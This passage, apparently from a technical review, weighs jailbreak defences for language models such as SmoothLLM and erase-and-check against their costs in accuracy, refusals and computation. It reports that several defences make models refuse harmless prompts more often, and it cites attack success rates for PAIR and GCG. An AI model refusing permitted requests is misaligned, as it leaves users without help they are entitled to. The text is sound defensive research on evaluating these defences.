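Their results for SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites, each used alone, follow a similar pattern. On Vicuna, correcting spelling lowered the clean-task score by 3.9 points, putting verbs in the past tense by 4.8, paraphrasing by 6.1, substituting synonyms by 9.0 and applying a Markdown layout by 11.0. Translating into French lowered it by 16.7 points, and summarising, which also stopped the most attacks, lowered it by 17.7.

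The trained policy, which summarises mainly hostile-looking prompts, lost only 2.6 points on Vicuna, less than any single rewrite. This figure might understate the loss, because the 50 harmless prompts in the policy's training data came from the same benchmark. But the policy lost a similar amount on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests not used in training, with drops of 2.5 points on Vicuna and 2.4 on GPT-3.5.

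Llama 2 doesn't fit the pattern. Spelling correction hardly changes a clean prompt, yet it lowered the model's score by 15 points. Llama 2 wrote its own corrections and may have written them badly, but a stronger rewriter helped little in a separate defence that uses a single paraphrased copy of each prompt. Llama 2 scored 29.2% with GPT-3.5's paraphrases and 28.2% with its own. The doubtful baseline may account for part of the 15-point loss.

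### A label or an exact requirement

A damaged prompt does less harm when the answer is one of a few labels. For example, a reader who sees only half of a film review can often still tell whether it is favourable. On the instruction-following benchmark, damage to a single word can make the response fail. One prompt asks for a letter urging a friend to vote, written entirely in lower case. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the random edits hit the word "all" before "lowercase letters", and the model wrote a good letter that scored zero because it contained capitals.

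AlpacaEval scores should drop less, because GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and an answer can get noticeably worse and still win. In tests by Ji and colleagues, swap edits cut the win rate from 86.9% to 58.7% on Vicuna and from 92.7% to 77.6% on GPT-3.5. The models lost 32% and 16% of their undefended scores, compared with 60% and 37% on instruction following. However, Vicuna lost 28 points on both benchmarks.

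The advantage of label tasks also shrinks after accounting for guessing. On PIQA, Llama 2 lost about 15 of its 77 points to swap edits, a fifth of its score but 55% of its margin over chance. That is not far from the proportional losses on instruction following, even though the edit rate on PIQA was half as high. Instruction ensembling lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point, probably more because its repairs barely change a clean instruction than because the task has two labels.

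An independent benchmark points the other way. Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, tested seven jailbreak defences on seven models with 570 questions from MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. SmoothLLM never cost more than a point:

| Model | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, SmoothLLM | Wrong refusals, no defence | Wrong refusals, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54% | 54% | 5% | 8% |
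| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 18% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 48% | 47% | 11% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 31% | 46% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 65% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 65% | 8% | 15% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77% | 77% | 9% | 12% |

These accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the PIQA results. Llama 2 scored close to chance on MMLU, so its accuracy couldn't fall much, but Llama 3 scored 41 points above chance and should have lost accuracy if a tenth or even a twentieth of the characters were wrong. A low edit rate would explain the result, as would a version of SmoothLLM that answers the original prompt once the vote has passed it, since the edits would then only cause extra refusals. Under either explanation, the figures don't show that models can read heavily garbled questions without losing accuracy.

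On the same benchmark, formatting errors can lower scores substantially even though the questions are multiple choice. Mistral v0.2 scored 18%, largely because answers that weren't in the requested format counted as wrong. A defence that fine-tunes the model to forget harmful knowledge raised its score to 50%, which Mai and colleagues attribute to better formatting.

### Answering the original prompt

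SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth both give the user a reply to an altered copy. A defence could instead use the copies only to decide whether to answer, and then answer the prompt as the user wrote it. Robey and colleagues tried this with a variant of SmoothLLM. Both the main text and the appendix give the rule as follows, with N = 10 in the experiments:

1. Edit N copies, run the model on each and judge whether each reply is a jailbreak.
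2. If the share of jailbroken replies exceeds (N − 1)/N, which means all N of them, return one of those replies.
3. Otherwise, return the model's reply to the original, unedited prompt.

They report that this matched the undefended clean score on instruction following at every edit rate and protected about as well as standard SmoothLLM. With 5% of characters edited, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna 43% of the time, compared with 47% under standard SmoothLLM and 82% with no defence. GCG's success rate fell from 58% to zero.

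The rule as printed can't have produced those attack figures, because a GCG prompt that works on the undefended model would almost always work under the rule too. If the model refuses even one of the ten copies, step 3 runs the original prompt, and the attack succeeds unless the prompt happens to fail on this second run. If all ten copies are jailbroken, step 2 returns a harmful reply.

The experiments may have used the reverse rule, under which the model answers the original prompt only if every copy received an answer, and otherwise refuses. That would explain the protection, but a single confused reply could block a harmless prompt. In the test of self-denoised smoothing, Vicuna gave confused replies to 4% of copies of readable prompts when SmoothLLM edited them at a 10% rate. If those replies counted as refusals and occurred independently, at least one of ten copies would fail for about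 a third of harmless prompts, and the clean score could hardly have matched the undefended one. It is unclear which rule the experiments followed, so the claim that the defence protects the model without lowering its clean score needs a fresh test.

Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing avoids both problems because it answers the original prompt only if most of the copies received an answer. With a 4% rate of confusion per copy, five or more of ten independent copies would almost never fail.

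In theory, then, the defence should lower accuracy only by refusing harmless prompts, apart from some random variation between runs. But in the table above, Qwen2.5 fell from 61.6% to 52.4% with rewrites chosen at random. If refusals alone caused the drop, the defence must have refused about 15% of the prompts that the model would have got right, which seems a lot for requests like the letter in lower case. In their worked example, Lin and colleagues mark the reply to the rewritten copy as right or wrong. If they scored the benchmark the same way, the published rule would reduce accuracy less than their table indicates.

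### Harmless prompts refused

Erase-and-check isolates this last cause, because it either rejects a prompt or passes it to the model unchanged. It still lowered scores on the instruction-following benchmark by between 12.7 and 27.2 points, nearly as much as SmoothLLM did.

The method rejects a prompt if its filter flags any of the shortened versions, so each version adds another chance of a false alarm. Ji and colleagues used each model as its own filter on 20 versions of every prompt. They also tested a simpler filter that asks the model once whether the prompt is harmful. The table gives the share of the benchmark's harmless prompts that each method flagged.

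| Model | One check | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 10.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama 2 | 20.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Most of the false alarms therefore come from the filter itself, and the deletions add 1 to 7 points. Improving the filter would help more than reducing the number of deletions. The Llama 2 version that Kumar and colleagues tested let through 97% of safe prompts, so the prompts and the wording of the check evidently matter a great deal.

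These false-alarm rates are too low to explain the accuracy losses. On GPT-3.5, erase-and-check rejected 3.1% of prompts, which could lower the score by at most 3.1 points, and only if the model would have answered all of them correctly. The score fell by 12.7 points. On Vicuna, the method flagged 17.5% of prompts and the score fell by 23.9 points. Either the false-alarm rates and accuracy scores come from different runs, or something other than refusals reduced the scores. Lin and colleagues also found large losses, so the loss is probably real for this way of running the method, but its cause is unclear.

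SmoothLLM also makes models refuse more often. Mai and colleagues measured this with 500 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Averaged over the seven models in their table, wrong refusals rose from 15% to 24%. A few of these refusals may be defensible, because the original dataset labelled half the prompts "harmless" and half "controversial". Some may also reflect confusion rather than caution, because a reply that apologised and then complied still counted as a refusal.

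Among the other defences in the same benchmark, only the perplexity filter did better. It added no wrong refusals, but it didn't reduce attack success either. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly raised wrong refusals to 40% on average and to 76% on both Llama models. It also reduced attack success slightly more than SmoothLLM did, by an average of 16% compared with 13%. Mai and colleagues combine three measures by taking the geometric mean of accuracy, the share of attacks that fail and the share of borderline prompts that get an answer. SmoothLLM scored 0.64, compared with 0.63 for using no defence. This score weights the three measures equally, but a company that fears one successful attack more than many annoyed users would choose different weights.

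### When a defence pays for itself

For damaged instructions, costs and benefits are both in points of accuracy, so they can be set against each other directly. Let c be the accuracy a defence loses on clean prompts, b the accuracy it gains on perturbed ones, and s the share of prompts that are perturbed. The defence raises average accuracy if s · b exceeds (1 − s) · c, which gives

s > c / (b + c)

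The averages from Agrawal and colleagues give rough values of b and c for the ensemble. Accuracy on perturbed instructions, estimated as before from PDR and clean accuracy, is 70.0% with no defence and 73.3% with the ensemble, so b is 3.3 points, and c is 0.1 points.

| Method | Clean loss (c) | Gain on perturbed (b) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-denoising, repeated | 0.1 | 4.4 | 2% |
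| Self-denoising | 0.1 | 4.1 | 2% |
| Instruction ensembling | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3% |
| Representation alignment | 0.3 | 3.1 | 9% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and repeated | 1.0 | 5.0 | 17% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.8 | −2.3 | never |

Perplexity smoothing is never worthwhile, because it lowers accuracy on both clean and perturbed instructions. Fine-tuned self-denoising improves overall accuracy over no defence once more than 17% of instructions are perturbed, but the more relevant comparison is with self-denoising without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gains about 0.7 points on perturbed instructions and loses 0.9 on clean ones, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 57% of instructions are perturbed.

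These shares are approximate, because they were calculated by multiplying averages rather than averaging products, and because the clean scores are rounded to a tenth of a point. A loss of 0.1 could be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the ensemble's break-even share could be anywhere from 0 to 6%. The value of b is also too large for everyday use, because the edits were found by searching for harmful ones. If ordinary mistakes did a third of the damage and the defences recovered the same fraction of it, the break-even share would rise to about 8% for the ensemble and 37% for fine-tuned self-denoising.

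One instruction is used for thousands of samples, so the relevant share is the share of instructions that are perturbed, not the share of model runs. A company with a single instruction can have somebody proofread it. The calculation matters more for a service that runs instructions written by its customers.

Jailbreaks need one more quantity, because a blocked attack and a spoiled answer are not in the same units. Let d be the reduction in attack success rate and w the number of good answers that one blocked attack is worth. The defence then pays if

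w > (1 − s) · c / (s · d)

Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is an attack of the PAIR type. With the attack and instruction-following results from Lin and colleagues, blocking one attack would have to be worth at least this many good answers:

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 400 | 3,800 |
| Erase-and-check | 200 | 1,000 |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | 35 | 300 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | 18 | 160 |

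The share of one in a thousand is invented, and at one in a hundred the figures would be about a tenth as large. They also come from a benchmark with unusually strict requirements, so the loss on ordinary chat is probably smaller. The comparison between defences depends less on these assumptions. On both models, SmoothLLM loses more than 20 times as many correct clean answers per blocked attack as Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. For every defence, this loss is several times larger on Qwen2.5, because that model resists PAIR better without a defence and has more accuracy to lose. If newer models continue in that direction, a defence of this kind will have to lose almost no accuracy on clean prompts to be worth running.

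### Queries and seconds

The defences also need extra computation. The table shows how many times the main model runs for one harmless prompt, with ten copies for the smoothing defences. It excludes runs of any second model that judges the replies.

| Method | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|
| No defence | 1 |
| Self-denoising | 1, plus one repair per instruction |
| Instruction ensembling | 5, plus five repairs per instruction |
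| Erase-and-check, 20 versions | 1, plus up to 20 runs of the filter |
| SmoothLLM | 10 |
| SemanticSmooth | 20 (ten rewrites and ten replies) |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 21 (the same, plus the original prompt) |

Methods that repair instructions have an advantage over jailbreak defences because they only need to repair each instruction once. Jailbreak defences have to run on every new prompt from an unknown user, since any of them could be an attack.

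How much longer the user waits depends on the hardware. When Robey and colleagues ran the copies in parallel, ten took only about half a second longer than two. In the test by Lin and colleagues, ten copies took 7.7 seconds, eleven times as long as an undefended reply. Mai and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.83 seconds for SmoothLLM and thought even that was enough to spoil the user's experience. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce computation, and a customer who pays by the token still pays for all ten replies.

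Timings on attack prompts probably understate the slowdown for ordinary users. Ji and colleagues capped replies to jailbreak prompts at 200 tokens, but allowed 1,024 tokens on instruction following and 3,072 on AlpacaEval, because short answers score badly there. SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth must generate every copy's reply in full, because the user may receive any of them. A defence that answers the original prompt could stop generating the copies' replies once it was clear whether the model was refusing, much as RESTA votes on only the first 20 tokens. This would remove most of the extra computation for long answers. The Disrupt-and-Rectify rule would allow early stopping, though Lin and colleagues did not try it.

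Smoothing for images usually takes far more than ten copies, because a formal guarantee requires precise estimates of probability. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) put the usual total at about 2,000 model runs per image, with 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. They point out that most of this computation is wasted, since most inputs are clean. They replace the certificate with a faster test, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of clean inputs so that the test rarely approves a label that an attacker has changed. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this reduced the total from 2,000 runs to 51, but certified 56% of images instead of 70%. A second version, which applies the full certificate only to images that the faster test rejects, certified 72%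 but still needed 829 runs.

Zargarbashi and colleagues hope to make such guarantees practical for language models too, but their method needs less computation because its guarantee is weaker. The full certificate holds for each image it covers, whereas the faster one holds on average, so that over many inputs at most 5% will be approved with a changed label. This average guarantee assumes that the clean inputs resemble the sample used to set the threshold, and that an attacker can make only small changes to them. Someone writing a jailbreak chooses the request as well as the wording, and can keep looking for requests on which the faster test fails.
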